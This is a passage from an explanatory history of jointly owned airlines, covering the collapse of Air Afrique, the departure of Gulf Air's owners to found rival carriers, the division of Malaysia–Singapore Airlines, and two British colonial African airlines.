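His plan worked for a few years, and passenger numbers rose to more than 800,000 a year. In 1994, the governments that used the CFA franc halved its value against the French franc. An aircraft instalment of 10 million French francs, which had cost Air Afrique 500 million CFA francs, now cost a billion. Tickets sold in Paris still brought in French francs, but tickets sold in Africa brought in CFA francs, and Air Afrique could hardly double its fares there.

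The shareholders put in about 30 billion CFA francs of new capital that year. The African Development Bank refused to contribute the $16 million expected under the plan. Air Afrique lost money in 1993 and 1994 and was heading for a loss of about $19 million in 1995. By 1996 it owed 180 billion CFA francs and was struggling to pay for the A310s.

The transport ministers of the eleven owner states met in April 1996. FlightGlobal wrote that they had sacked Roland-Billecart, as the unions had been demanding. Marc Amoussou Adeble of the airline's communications department replied in a letter, which FlightGlobal also published, that Roland-Billecart had resigned. The ministers had decided to change the statutes and split his job into two, so that as chairman he would no longer manage the company. The two accounts differ mostly in wording, since the owners took away his management powers and he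 left.

The letter and the article disagree about more than that:

- An unnamed source inside the airline blamed the debt on his leasing policy, and asked why he had sold a DC-10 that Air Afrique had already paid for. Adeble answered that keeping the DC-10 would have added 15 billion CFA francs to the loss for 1994.
- Critics suspected him of helping Air France, for instance by dropping a weekly flight from Lagos to Paris. Adeble replied that Air Afrique needed the partnership more than Air France did.
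- FlightGlobal thought that the airline needed 200 billion CFA francs in new capital. Adeble said that 20 to 50 billion would be enough.

Adeble had an obvious interest in defending his employer. He seems to have been too optimistic about its finances, since Air Afrique lost 23.3 billion CFA francs in 1996 and 6.6 billion in 1997. But he was probably right that the company had too little capital. The equality rule made this hard to fix, because all eleven governments had to pay the same amount in the years after a devaluation that had hurt most of them.

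### Five governments that did not pay

Roland-Billecart's successor, Harry Tirvengadum, came from Air Mauritius. In 1998 Air Afrique defaulted on four of its A310s, and in July the aircraft went back to the creditors. The owners had planned a special fund to pay for the aircraft, with a billion CFA francs from each state, but the trade magazine Airline Business reported that five of the eleven never paid.

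Six governments paid their contribution of a billion CFA francs, about $1.7 million at the time, while five did not, leaving roughly $8.5 million unpaid. That money would not have rescued the airline, whose total debt was 180 billion CFA francs. But a lender had little reason to trust the owners with more money when nearly half of them would not pay $1.7 million each to keep four aircraft.

Some of the losses had nothing to do with the owners' conduct. A civil war in the Republic of the Congo kept Air Afrique out of Brazzaville for nine months in 1997. The war and an unfavourable dollar rate together cost the airline 13 billion CFA francs, twice its loss for the year. Tirvengadum expected a profit of 4 billion for 1998. Raphael Bijr, a consultant in Paris, said that Tirvengadum had failed to cut unprofitable routes and should leave.

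### The rescue of 2001

In November 2000 the owners turned to the World Bank, which gave $800,000 for a restructuring. They hired the consulting firm SH&E and Jeffrey Erickson, an American who had run the airlines TWA and Reno Air. The governments said they would now stay out of the airline's management.

The consultants found that nobody knew how much Air Afrique owed. Its accounting software could not handle dates after 1999, so the company had kept no general ledger since December 1999. It had more than 150 bank accounts in different countries, and Scott Gibson of SH&E told Airline Business that this made it very difficult to know how much cash there was. Air Afrique had eight aircraft, but its published timetable needed eleven. Passengers called it "Air Maybe", and one of Erickson's recent predecessors, Pape Sow Thiam, had flown to Paris with Air France.

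Erickson said that airlines normally employ 100 to 200 people per aircraft. Air Afrique had 4,200 employees, or 525 for each of its eight aircraft. By June it had only six aircraft, and he hoped to acquire four more. Even with ten, it would have had 420 employees per aircraft. SH&E wanted to cut the workforce to about 1,800, and started by dismissing the entire management team and the department heads.

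The World Bank agreed to help pay for redundancies. In April it gave the owners two options: close Air Afrique without replacing it, or restructure or close it and create a new regional company. Employees protested outside the Bank's office in Abidjan. On 13 June officials from the member states, including four presidents, met there to choose. They announced that they would ask France for help and did not mention either option.

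In August they agreed on a plan with Air France. A new company, Nouvelle Air Afrique, would buy the old one's assets. Air France would own 35% of it, up from just under 12% of the old company, and the states' share would fall from 68% to between 20% and 22%. Air France was ready to invest up to €19 million, about half of what the assets would cost, and thought the new company could take on half the staff.

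The plan failed over jobs and route rights. According to African Aviation's *Air Afrique goes bankrupt* (2002), Air France asked for exclusive rights on the most important routes for ten years. The 1961 treaty had given Air Afrique much the same rights, but by 2001 several members no longer wanted to grant them to anyone, because Senegal had started its own airline with Royal Air Maroc and domestic carriers elsewhere were taking over routes that Air Afrique could no longer fly.

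Meanwhile the company stopped paying its staff. The pilots went on strike for ten days in October. When they returned, the cabin crews stayed on strike because they had not been paid for three months (VOA's *Air Afrique Resumes Some Flights, but Still Faces Challenges* (2001)). A leasing company took back the Boeing 737s and Airbus A330s. In early January 2002 Air Afrique returned its last aircraft, an A300, to avoid defaulting on the rent. It then had more than 4,000 employees and no aircraft. None of the shareholders would put in more money, and on 7 February the eleven states and the French shareholders agreed to declare it bankrupt.

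### What the airline owed

Much of the difference between the published debt figures comes from exchange rates. The CFA franc lost about a third of its value against the dollar between 1996 and 2001, so the same debt looked smaller over time in American reports. The aviation journalist Mackenzie gave the last figure in euros, and the CFA franc has had a fixed rate against the euro since 1999. In the table, the dollar amounts for 1996 and 1998 and the CFA amounts for 2001 and 2002 are conversions at the exchange rates of the time.

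| Date | CFA francs | US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 180 billion | about $360 million | FlightGlobal |
| 1998 | 180 billion | about $310 million | Airline Business |
| June 2001 | about 185 billion | $240 million | Taipei Times |
| November 2001 | about 335 billion | $460 million | VOA |
| February 2002 | about 335 billion | $445 million (€510 million) | Mackenzie |

In CFA francs there are really only two figures for the debt, about 180 billion until June 2001 and about 335 billion from November. Air Afrique can't have lost 150 billion in five months. That is more than half of its sales for all of 1997, and by 2001 it was flying only a handful of aircraft. The later figure probably includes debts that earlier totals had left out, such as unpaid wages, aircraft rent and bills in the offices abroad. The debt had already risen without explanation once before. When Erickson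 arrived in January 2001, it was $40 million higher than in November 2000, and he could not say why.

The lower figure is therefore too low for 2001 and may have been too low for years. The governments were negotiating about a company whose debts could have been almost twice what they thought.

### Who killed Air Afrique

*Air Afrique* (Amankwah-Amoah and Debrah, 2014), the fullest scholarly account, divides the airline's life into a golden age, Africanisation, escalating indecision, escalating commitment and dissolution. It uses these stages to weigh two general explanations of why organisations fail: that outside forces decide the outcome and managers can do little, or that managers' own choices matter most.

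The first and last stages are easy to recognise, since fleet and passenger numbers grew steadily in the early years and the company fell apart in 2001. The 1994 recapitalisation looks like an example of "escalating commitment", the management-research term for putting more into a failing venture because of what one has already put in. But the term does not describe all eleven governments in 1998, when five of them would not pay $1.7 million. By then they still wanted the airline but were not committed to paying for it, which was what mattered to its creditors.

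Africanisation is the most disputed stage. In the early decades, French expatriates held the supervisory posts and most skilled jobs. The New York Times reporter wrote that the decline began "by all accounts" when Africans took over the top administrative posts in the early 1980s. Karim Nana, a mechanic from Burkina Faso who had joined in 1975, agreed that the company had been unable to train the new people properly. Bah Amadou, a retired technician, remembered that anyone with a staff name tag could send tonnes of cargo for free, while the airline refused customers a few extra kilograms.

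The timing fits, but other things happened in the same years. When the airline ran a deficit in 1983, two thirds of its pilots and flight engineers were still foreigners, and strikes by crews were one cause of the deficit. Two of the richer member states had left, and UTA was competing for the best routes. Seven years under a French president, with French managers at first, did not solve the airline's problems either.

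Many employees blamed outsiders. Nana called the airline's end "a well-planned death by the West". Jacobin's *Air Afrique Was a Powerful Symbol of African Liberation* (2024) takes a related view and treats the collapse as part of Africa's "neoliberal regression" after the hopes of independence.

The case against the World Bank is weak. The Bank became involved at the end of 2000, more than two years after the creditors had taken back the A310s, so it did not cause the losses of the 1990s. It may have influenced how the airline ended, because it proposed closing it and its insistence on redundancies set the staff against the rescue.

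The employees had a better case against France. A French shareholder competed with Air Afrique for decades, and in 2001 Air France asked for a ten-year monopoly on the best routes in exchange for €19 million. VOA reported that some people accused it of driving Air Afrique out of business to dominate the market. Air France did stand to gain passengers if Air Afrique closed, but it was the only airline that offered to invest, and the presidents chose to ask France for help. If it had wanted Air Afrique to fail, it could have refused to negotiate. It seems more likely that Air France was willing to own a profitable airline in the region on its own terms, and did not much mind when the owners refused.

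Adeble mentioned another outside cause in the letter, a "closet" deregulation that let scheduled and charter airlines compete for Air Afrique's passengers. ICAO's account gives this less weight. Open competition came late to the region, and most observers did not regard it as a major cause of the collapse.

### Why it lasted so long

Air Afrique lasted 41 years even though its owners could leave easily and did not pay their bills, its hub was resented, and one of its shareholders was a competitor. East African Airways had most of these problems and closed after 31 years. In 1985 Fadugba already found Air Afrique's resilience remarkable.

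Air Afrique lasted partly because no single owner could bring it down. In East Africa, three governments each held a third of the airline, and two of them stopped it by withholding ticket money. At Air Afrique, each state held only 6% or 7%, so the others could carry on when Cameroon and Gabon left and Burkina Faso threatened to.

Money also moved more easily between the members. Nearly all of them used one of two closely linked versions of the same currency, both with a fixed rate against the French franc. The main exception was Mauritania, which introduced its own currency in 1973. In an annex to the treaty, the members had also promised to let the company transfer funds and obtain the foreign exchange it needed. Niger's government therefore had less reason to hold on to ticket revenue than Uganda's did, although the airline's 150 bank accounts make it hard to be sure that no member government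 tried.

Most of the members had no good alternative to Air Afrique. Chad, Niger and Burkina Faso are poor and landlocked, and the airline was one of their few reliable connections to the outside world. When it faltered in 2001, a traveller from Chad to the Ivory Coast sometimes had to fly via Paris. The two states that left were among the few that could expect to fill their own jets. Airlines run by a single state could fail too, as Ghana Airways and Nigeria Airways did soon after Air Afrique.

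The other big reason was France, which provided capital, crews and, in 1989, a chief executive. This support kept Air Afrique flying through crises that its owners could not have paid for. It also let them put off decisions about jobs and routes, which they still had not made when France stopped offering help on terms they could accept.

Air Afrique's lifespan overstates how well it did in its last ten years. It lost money every year from 1993 to 1997, gave back aircraft it could not pay for and then stopped keeping proper accounts. A private company in that state would probably have closed sooner.

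### A new joint airline in the Sahel

In 1995, while Air Afrique was still operating, ECOWAS started planning another regional carrier, called Ecoair. The idea of a shared airline persisted after Air Afrique went bankrupt, but smaller airlines such as Air Burkina and Air Senegal quickly took over many of its routes.

In April 2026 three former members of Air Afrique, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, signed an agreement in Niamey to create another joint airline. Their military governments have formed a confederation, and they also want to share maintenance, training and purchasing, and to set up a common office for investigating accidents (Sahel Intelligence, *L'AES : Signature d'un accord de création d'une compagnie aérienne commune*, 2026). A week later, Niger's transport minister said that flights could start before the end of the year. The airline would begin with a few aircraft, possibly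 Embraer 190s, which are fairly small jets that all three countries could maintain together, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Aviation civile : le Niger prépare un changement majeur pour son Code* (2026).

They have a practical reason to hurry. Air France used to fly to Bamako seven times a week, Ouagadougou five times and Niamey four times. It suspended all these flights in August 2023, after the coup in Niger, and has since closed its office in Mali for good (Bluewin's *Air France ferme définitivement sa représentation locale au Mali* (2026)). Corsair, another French airline, suspended its flights to Bamako in May 2026 after jihadist attacks reached the city.

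Three owners should find it easier to agree than eleven, and none of them has a city that would dominate the network as Abidjan did. But all three are landlocked and poor, and the coastal states that supplied much of Air Afrique's traffic are not taking part. All three governments have also fallen out with France, so they can't expect it to step in when the airline runs out of money.

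## Gulf Air: owners who founded rival airlines

Gulf Air's owners were far richer than Air Afrique's, yet three of the four left between 2002 and 2007, and each put its money into its own airline.

Gulf Air began in 1950 as Gulf Aviation, a small Bahrain airline that flew mostly for oil firms. BOAC controlled it until 1973, when the governments of Bahrain, Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates, bought its shares. They made Gulf Air the flag carrier of all four in a treaty of 1 January 1974. It had 800 employees that summer and about 3,300 by the start of 1976, according to Ingram's *Gulf Air Company*. In 1983 it carried 2.6 million passengers and made a record profit of $51.8 million.

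### The rules of 1978

In May 1978 the owners signed a new agreement in Doha, Qatar, which moved the business from a company registered in England to one founded by treaty. Bahrain approved it in *Legislative Decree No. (10) of 1978*, which the country's Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission has translated. Each state took a quarter of the capital, 7 million Bahraini dinars, and appointed three of the twelve directors. The board decided by simple majority, and the chairman, who came from a different state each year, could break a tie. If directors voted with their governments and the states split two against two, the side with the chairman could win, but it might lose the same vote a year later.

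The head office was in Bahrain, but holders of three quarters of the shares could move it, so the other three owners could together overrule Bahrain. The company could not make its owners pay for more than the shares they had subscribed for. Issuing new shares took two thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting, so any two states could block it.

The states promised Gulf Air the exclusive right to fly scheduled services between their territories and from there to other countries. But the next clause required them only to "consider the interests of the Company" when they gave rights to another airline, which implies that they might do so. A director needed permission to sit on a competitor's board, yet his government was free to own the competitor. The SAS partners had ruled this out with their non-compete clause. Disputes went to the "higher authorities" of the member states, with no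 arbitrator.

Leaving Gulf Air was easy. After four years, a state could withdraw on six months' notice, and the other states would divide its shares equally. If the two sides could not agree on what each owed, experts would decide.

The agreement set no quota of flights for each capital. Bahrain was the main hub, but Gulf Air also ran hubs in Doha, Abu Dhabi and Muscat, the capital of Oman. It trained crews in Doha, maintained its aircraft in Abu Dhabi and registered them in Oman, as Kingsley-Jones described in Flight International in about 1999. This gave every owner something, but it was inefficient. Aircraft flew empty between Bahrain and Abu Dhabi for maintenance, and managers expected that doing light maintenance in Bahrain would be as good as adding one aircraft to the fleet of 28. The number of flights to each hub often depended on which owner's turn it was to run the airline, according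 to FlightGlobal's *Reality check*.

### Dubai starts alone

Dubai, another of the emirates, never owned a share of Gulf Air. The National's *How Emirates took flight for the first time to begin 40 years* (2025) recounts that Gulf Air cut its services to Dubai in the early 1980s, just as the city's economy was expanding. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, now Dubai's ruler, asked Maurice Flanagan, who ran the local airport services company, to start an airline with $10 million. The airline, Emirates, began flying to Karachi and Mumbai in October 1985 with two aircraft leased from Pakistan International Airlines. Emirates says it received no subsidy and no protection from competitors.

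Several of Emirates' managers came from Gulf Air, including Tim Clark, who later became Emirates' president. They kept Gulf Air's emphasis on a strong brand and new aircraft but built the airline around one hub. In 1999–2000 Emirates carried 4.7 million passengers, as many as Gulf Air had carried from all its hubs in 1997.

The owners of Gulf Air could see what a hub did for a city, and economic growth was making a hub more affordable. Suppose its own airline would cost a state $100 million a year more than its share of a joint one, and a hub at home would bring in $40 million a year in tourism and trade. The state would be $60 million a year better off sharing. As its economy grew, more travellers would fill its own airline's aircraft, and the extra cost might fall to $70 million while the hub's value rose to $90 million. Sharing would then leave the state $20 million a year worse off. A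 very rich state may not wait for that point, because it can afford to run an airline at a loss.

### Owners on both sides

Qatar and Oman started competing with Gulf Air while they were still among its owners. Qatar Airways began flying to Dubai in January 1994, at fares well below Gulf Air's, and Oman's carrier was already flying the profitable route to India. Bahrain asked for a meeting of the owners that February, according to *Gulf Air to face new airlines* in the business magazine MEED. The request did not stop either venture. In 1996, the Qatari government, which still owned a quarter of Gulf Air, told foreign workers from South Asia to fly with Qatar Airways instead, Endres reported in Flight International.

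Some Qataris also had a financial interest in Gulf Air. When Qatar Airways' chief executive, Sheikh Hamad Al-Thani, had to resign in November 1996, he claimed that Gulf Air's shareholders had put pressure on his board. He also told Airline Business, in an article on FlightGlobal, that his chairman stood to lose $10 million a year in commissions as Gulf Air's sales agent in Qatar. Qatar Airways' erratic choice of aircraft had probably contributed to his resignation.

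Gulf Air had bought too many aircraft, and in 1995 it lost $159 million while carrying about 4.8 million passengers. Abu Dhabi, the richest owner, considered paying for a rescue in return for control. It wanted a hub to rival Dubai's and might have moved Gulf Air's main base from Bahrain to Abu Dhabi.

In January 1997 the owners failed to agree on putting about $260 million into the airline. FlightGlobal reported that Oman and Qatar would neither pay nor let Bahrain and Abu Dhabi increase their stakes. If the 1978 voting rules still applied, Oman and Qatar could together block any issue of shares. Their refusal made sense for governments with rival airlines, because their existing stakes gave them a say in what a competitor did, even if they no longer wanted to put money in. In April all four owners agreed to provide $200 million as a "loan", which left their shares equal. They had the money,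 and had disagreed over whether providing it should change their stakes. A year later, five of Air Afrique's owners failed to pay far smaller sums.

The airline made a profit of $48.1 million in 1997, but only $8.3 million of it came from operations. Most of the rest came from selling aircraft.

### Qatar goes first

Gulf Air lost $98.1 million in 2000. Its owners put in $159.2 million in May 2001, but it still lost $132.3 million that year. In April 2002 it asked them for another $272.5 million, or about $68 million from each of the four. Qatar announced on 29 May that it was leaving. The other three contributed only $27 million each, according to MEED's *Qatar exits Gulf Air* (2002). They added $238 million in December.

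Qatari officials said the rescue was unlikely to work, according to BBC News' *Qatar ditches Gulf Air stake* (2002). Qatar also complained of inefficiency and poor management. These complaints were reasonable after two such years, but the government had wanted to concentrate on Qatar Airways for some time, and MEED's *Last chance saloon* (2002) described Qatar's departure as unsurprising. The government did not have to fund the new airline alone, because private investors held half of it until the state bought them out in 2013, according to The Jordan Times' *Qatar Airways goes under state ownership* (2014).

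The treaty gave Qatar until December to change its mind about leaving, and it did not. The remaining owners had said only that they would "consider" compensating Qatar for its quarter share, given the company's condition. The company had debts of about $800 million, so the share may have been worth nothing.

### Abu Dhabi leaves a profitable airline

Abu Dhabi founded Etihad Airways in 2003. On 13 September 2005, the governments of Bahrain and Oman confirmed that Abu Dhabi would leave Gulf Air, according to Travel News Asia's *Abu Dhabi to withdraw its shareholding in Gulf Air* (2005). Abu Dhabi planned to withdraw over six months, by March 2006, but Gulf News' *Bahrain now sole owner of Gulf Air* dates its departure to December 2005.

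Abu Dhabi left Gulf Air because it wanted to become a centre for business and tourism, according to MEED's *Abu Dhabi calls time on Gulf Air* (2005). It was spending $6.8 billion on its airport to raise capacity from about 5 million passengers a year to 20 million by 2010, and Etihad planned to carry about 8 million passengers within five years. Losses cannot explain the exit, since in April 2005 Gulf Air had announced its first profit since 1997, after a three-year recovery that Abu Dhabi had helped fund.

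In 1996 Abu Dhabi had tried to get its hub by taking over Gulf Air. Qatar's departure made that harder in one respect, because Bahrain now held a third of the shares, enough under the 1978 rules to stop the others from moving the head office. Equal ownership protected Bahrain from Abu Dhabi, its richest partner, but it also meant Abu Dhabi could get its hub only by leaving.

### Oman changes its mind

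Bahrain and Oman then each owned half of the airline and agreed on new capital. Gulf Air expanded its hub in Muscat to replace the one in Abu Dhabi. But early in 2007 Oman decided to cut its stake to 20% and raise its holding in Oman Air to more than 80%, according to FlightGlobal's *Oman drops Gulf Air*. In May it gave up the remaining 20%, which surprised Gulf Air's managers. Bahrain became the sole owner on 5 May, although settling the details took until the end of the year.

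Gulf Air was losing more than $1 million a day. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Bahrain Takes Full Ownership of Gulf Air* (2007) reports that the airline planned to dismiss about 1,500 people, a quarter of its staff, and to spend $822 million of new money. Peter Hill, Oman Air's chief executive, told Flight International in 2009 that Oman had moved the money it had been investing in Gulf Air to Oman Air. Oman Air carried 2 million passengers in 2008 and lost about $100 million. Half of Gulf Air's losses at the 2007 rate would have been over $180 million a year, so Oman may have saved money by leaving. Keeping a 20% stake might also have saved money, but Oman would then have been paying for part of a competitor while having little say in it.

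The rules gave a committee six months to work out who owed what when the owners parted, but in February 2012 Gulf Air was still claiming $310 million from Oman, according to Gulf Business' *Oman Owes Gulf Air $310mn* (2012). Since the 1978 agreement limited each owner's liability to its shares, the claim may have been for capital that Oman had promised but not paid.

| | Qatar | Abu Dhabi | Oman |
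|---|---|---|---|
| Own carrier flying by | January 1994 | late 2003 | early 1994 |
| Exit announced | May 2002 | September 2005 | May 2007 |
| Gulf Air's finances at the time | $132.3 million loss in 2001 | first profit since 1997 | losing over $1 million a day |

### Were the owners too rich to share?

Joint airlines can break up because their owners are rich as well as because they are poor. Gulf Air broke up because three of its owners could afford their own airlines and preferred them. Even Air Afrique first lost Cameroon and Gabon, which were among its richer members. Poverty still matters in other cases, since a government that cannot contribute more capital when asked can bring down an airline it wants to keep.

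Wealth does not fully explain the Gulf exits, however. Oil had already transformed these economies by the mid-1980s, but Qatar and Oman waited almost another decade to start airlines, and did so shortly before a regional slump. Abu Dhabi was the richest but left after Qatar. Emirates' success fits the timing better, because it showed the others what they could do with their money. Abu Dhabi also had more reason to wait, since one of its citizens ran Gulf Air from 1996 and it could still hope to gain control of the airline.

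Oman's motives were different. Hill said the country was developing tourism to prepare for being less rich when its oil and gas ran out in the coming decades.

Lebel (2019), a geographer who studies civil aviation, attributes the rise of the Gulf carriers mainly to rulers who wanted to stay in power. This is compatible with the argument from wealth, since wealth explains only how a ruler could pay for an airline. The Scandinavian governments were rich too, but they stayed together in SAS for half a century. They had a contract that made leaving expensive, and no neighbour had shown them that a single city could build a worldwide airline by carrying other countries' passengers.

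### Bahrain on its own

Gulf Air carried just under 6 million passengers in 2008, more than in the 1990s, but it now had a single hub in a small country. Chief executive Björn Naf promised to win back the Gulf and ordered new aircraft. Samer Majali, who succeeded him in 2009, warned employees that the airline could not keep relying on subsidies and decided to focus on regional routes. Bookings fell by a quarter during the 2011 protests, and in early 2012 the airline dropped several routes while asking the government for money. Members of parliament blamed the management, but according to Zawya (2012), the real cause of the airline's troubles was the loss of three hubs in five years.

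Bahrain has kept the airline anyway, under its sovereign wealth fund, Mumtalakat. Gulf Air has a home market of about 1.5 million people, and for years it seemed unsure whether to keep competing for transfer passengers, according to FlightGlobal. AGBI reported that in 2023 it had ten times as much capacity in Bahrain as any other airline but was losing market share. It is far smaller than Emirates, but it now flies 46 aircraft to 65 destinations, compared with at most 60 destinations in the mid-1990s, when four governments owned it.

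## Malaysia–Singapore Airlines and the colonial carriers: divisions by agreement

Gulf Air's owners left one at a time, but Malaysia and Singapore divided their joint airline, Malaysia–Singapore Airlines (MSA), between them. In January 1971 they announced that it would become two companies, which took over on 1 October 1972. MSA was having its most profitable year yet when its owners decided to divide it.

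### A national airline based abroad

British companies founded Malayan Airways in 1937, and it began flying from Singapore in 1947. The governments of Malaya and Singapore bought shares in 1957, and in 1963 both territories became part of Malaysia. When Singapore left the federation in August 1965, Malaysia's national airline had its head office, workshops and main airport in another country.

The two governments decided to keep the airline together. In May 1966 they signed a ten-year agreement that turned it into MSA, and hoped it would work as well as SAS, according to The Milelion's *MSA* (2021), a blog post based on newspaper cuttings. Each government held 42.79% of the shares, according to Saifuddin and Sundara Raja's archival study, *The End of Malaysia-Singapore Airlines (MSA)* (2023). Brunei, BOAC, Qantas and two shipping companies held the rest.

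Unlike SAS, MSA had no third large owner to settle a disagreement. If its votes followed its shares, neither government could win a vote without support from the small shareholders. Two of these, BOAC and Qantas, had little reason to side with one government against the other, because they used both countries' airports.

Financial trouble did not cause MSA's breakup. The airline lost only $6,000 in 1966/67, and by 1970/71 it was earning $42.5 million before tax on revenue of $225.5 million. Its passenger numbers rose from 712,000 to 1.56 million over the same period.

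### Kuantan or London

Singapore is a single city with no domestic flights, so it wanted MSA to expand abroad. Malaysia needed flights between its own towns because its roads were poor and the states of Sabah and Sarawak lie across the sea on Borneo. Malaysians flying to Borneo from the peninsula had to stop over in Singapore, and their government wanted direct flights.

MSA's managing director, Keith Hamilton, said the airline lost money on flights to Alor Setar, Kuala Terengganu and Kuantan but made money on routes between the peninsula and Borneo. Robert Kuok, the Malaysian businessman who chaired MSA for two years, also recalled that domestic routes were profitable. In his memoir, quoted in Malay Mail (2017), he says that Singapore didn't expect them to become a big business. The governments were probably arguing less about current losses than about where MSA should expand.

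Singapore said that if Malaysia wanted unprofitable routes, the Malaysian government should subsidise them, as the rules of East African Airways had required. Malaysia wanted MSA to pay for them out of its profits. Singapore would then have borne about 43 cents of every dollar lost on flights to Kuantan, which few Singaporeans needed.

They also disagreed about workshops, jobs and cash:

- Malaysia wanted an engineering base in Kuala Lumpur. Singapore objected to paying for two sets of workshops, but accepted a small base at Subang, Kuala Lumpur's airport, for Fokker F-27 propeller aircraft. Malaysia had to pay for the building and keep maintenance costs no higher than in Singapore.
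- Malaysians complained that they had difficulty getting senior and technical posts. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, offered to recruit cabin crew and other staff with a higher school certificate equally from both countries. He pointed out that most of the Singaporeans on the staff had originally come from Malaya.
- Malaysia disliked the fact that all receipts from offices abroad went through the head office in Singapore. Singapore considered this a matter of efficiency.

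So the governments could compromise on particular issues. Saifuddin and Sundara Raja think Lee gave way partly because Britain was withdrawing its troops from the region, which made good relations with Malaysia more important. But in September 1968 the Malaysian prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, complained that MSA was making decisions without consulting his government. Two years of talks failed to settle how the owners should make decisions.

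Kuok remembered that whenever one side proposed a resolution at a board meeting, the other objected. He also claimed that Singapore negotiated ruthlessly to force a split. He was writing decades later, but he was not hostile to Singapore, since he credited its directors with almost all the useful work. But Malaysia had been unhappy since at least 1968, and many people in both countries wanted a national airline for prestige. A last attempt to save MSA by setting up a separate local airline for Malaysia failed, and on 25 January 1971 MSA announced the split.

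That March, Hwang Soo Jin, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked whether the governments could not have reconciled their aims, according to the Parliament of Singapore's *Order Paper* (1971). The finance minister, Hon Sui Sen, told parliament that the differences had become irreconcilable.

### Who got what

The planners expected the division to take at least two years, but it took twenty months. Two bodies, one Singaporean and one Malaysian, were to run MSA's affairs in the meantime. The airline kept expanding and started flying to London in June 1971, after Singapore's airport unions had worked slowly on BOAC's aircraft and Lee had pressed the British high commissioner for landing rights.

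The negotiators mostly left assets where they were already in use. According to Ang's *A Great Way to Fly* (2022), Singapore Airlines took over more than $180 million of MSA's assets. Malaysian Airline System (MAS) got the smaller aircraft and a sum of money that Saifuddin and Sundara Raja describe only as "substantial".

| | Singapore Airlines | Malaysian Airline System |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | five Boeing 707s, five Boeing 737s, two Fokker F-27s | the other Fokkers and small Britten-Norman Islanders |
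| Routes | most international routes | Malaysian domestic routes and short flights abroad |
| Property | head office, main engineering base, flight kitchen, reservations computer, most overseas offices | small hangar at Subang, other equipment in Malaysia |

MSA had 22 aircraft when the governments began planning the split, so the division was nearly even by number, but Singapore got all the jets. A cash payment can correct such an imbalance. Suppose two equal owners divide an airline with net assets of $100 million, and one takes $80 million in property and the other $20 million. The first then pays the second $30 million, so that each ends up with $50 million.

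This method works better than giving each owner half of everything. Under the liquidation clause in the SAS agreement, each partner would have received some aircraft of every type. Two airlines with two or three Boeing 707s each would both have needed pilots, spare parts and mechanics for them. The cash method avoids this duplication, but the owners have to agree on what everything is worth, and one of them must be able to pay.

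Dividing the staff was harder. MAS started with 3,286 employees and had to find about half of them outside MSA. Singapore Airlines kept much of the experienced management. Its first chairman, J.Y. Pillay, had been one of MSA's joint heads during the transition and stayed until 1996, according to Mothership (2020).

Malaysia didn't want to depend on Singapore for expertise, so it hired Qantas as an adviser. Keith Hamilton, MSA's former managing director, led the Qantas team, so MAS still gained some of MSA's knowledge through Qantas.

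### The fight over three letters

The brand caused the worst quarrel. MSA had spent about S$30 million on advertising since 1966. In January 1972 Singapore announced that its new airline would be called Mercury Singapore Airlines, and the airline's managing director, Lim Chin Beng, said openly that the name would preserve the initials MSA. The Malaysian government accused Singapore of bad faith, saying there had been a gentleman's agreement not to use them. Pillay said he knew of no such agreement.

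Unlike an aircraft, a brand has no obvious market price, and two competing airlines can't both use the same initials without confusing passengers. There was talk of Singapore paying S$50 million for the goodwill. In March Lee agreed to let a court decide, but the governments settled in June instead. Singapore gave up the name and the initials, and each airline could advertise itself as MSA's successor at its own expense.

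The settlement threw away some of the value of a name on which MSA had spent S$30 million. But Singapore Airlines kept other parts of the brand, including the sarong kebaya uniform that the French designer Pierre Balmain had created for MSA's stewardesses in 1968.

The dispute had also held up talks on an air services agreement, which the two countries needed to set landing rights and divide the busy route between Singapore and Kuala Lumpur. After June the talks could resume. The governments had managed to divide aircraft and buildings while arguing over the name, but they could not leave the route undecided for long.

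### How the successors did

In October 1972, Lee told the staff of Singapore Airlines that he would close the airline if it didn't make a profit. It had no domestic market, and the government, its only shareholder, refused to help it financially, according to the South China Morning Post's *How J.Y. Pillay helped Lee Kuan Yew*. In 1978 the airline ordered $2.1 billion worth of Boeings, then one of the largest civilian aircraft deals ever. It first reported an annual net loss in 2019/20.

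MAS began with much less but also did well at first. It made M$4.0 million after tax in its first six months and M$12.1 million in its first full year. Income from short international flights helped pay for services to remote places in Sabah and Sarawak, where it served 17 airfields in 1972 and 25 in 1980. It started flying to London in July 1974. By 1981/82 it was carrying 4.8 million passengers a year.

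In March 1982, however, MAS ended its tenth financial year with a loss of M$39.1 million. In the nine years before that, it had earned only about M$98 million after tax in total, little more than twice what MSA had earned before tax in 1970/71 alone.

In 2024 Izham Ismail, the head of MAS's present parent company, blamed the split for the airline's decline, saying "we set up MAS to fail on the very first day", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Move to split up Malaysia-Singapore Airlines caused MAS’s decline, says Izham* (2024). He did not elaborate, and nine profitable years are hard to reconcile with his claim. He has a better case if he means that MAS started without the international network that made MSA so profitable, and had to support rural flights with its remaining routes. But the Malaysian government didn't renationalise the airline until the 2010s, and four decades of management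 and government decisions probably had more to do with its decline than the terms of the 1972 split.

### Two colonial airlines

Britain's African colonies also shared airlines, two of which broke up fairly quietly. In 1946 BOAC set up the West African Airways Corporation for Nigeria, the Gold Coast, Sierra Leone and the Gambia, which had little in common politically except British rule. Nigeria held 68% of the airline, and its hub was in Lagos.

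The Gold Coast became independent as Ghana in 1957 and founded Ghana Airways in July 1958, with BOAC as a minority partner. The joint airline closed on 30 September, and the next day a Nigerian company took over its assets and liabilities. Nigeria remained a British colony for another two years.

Deciding who should inherit this airline was easier than with MSA because one owner held two thirds of the shares and had the hub. The other three owners in effect withdrew. Sierra Leone and the Gambia could not afford airlines of their own and partnered with British United Airways.

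Central African Airways also dated from 1946. It belonged to Southern Rhodesia, Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland, which are now Zimbabwe, Zambia and Malawi. In 1953 Britain united the three territories in the Federation of Rhodesia and Nyasaland. The federation broke up at the end of 1963, but the airline continued.

In 1964 Central African Airways set up a subsidiary in each country: Air Malawi, Zambia Airways and Air Rhodesia. The subsidiaries flew under the joint parent until it was wound up in 1967, which gave the three countries more than three years to build up their own airlines before losing the shared one. The arrangement worked even though Southern Rhodesia's white minority government illegally declared independence in 1965, which Zambia's government strongly opposed.

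### Why they could plan it

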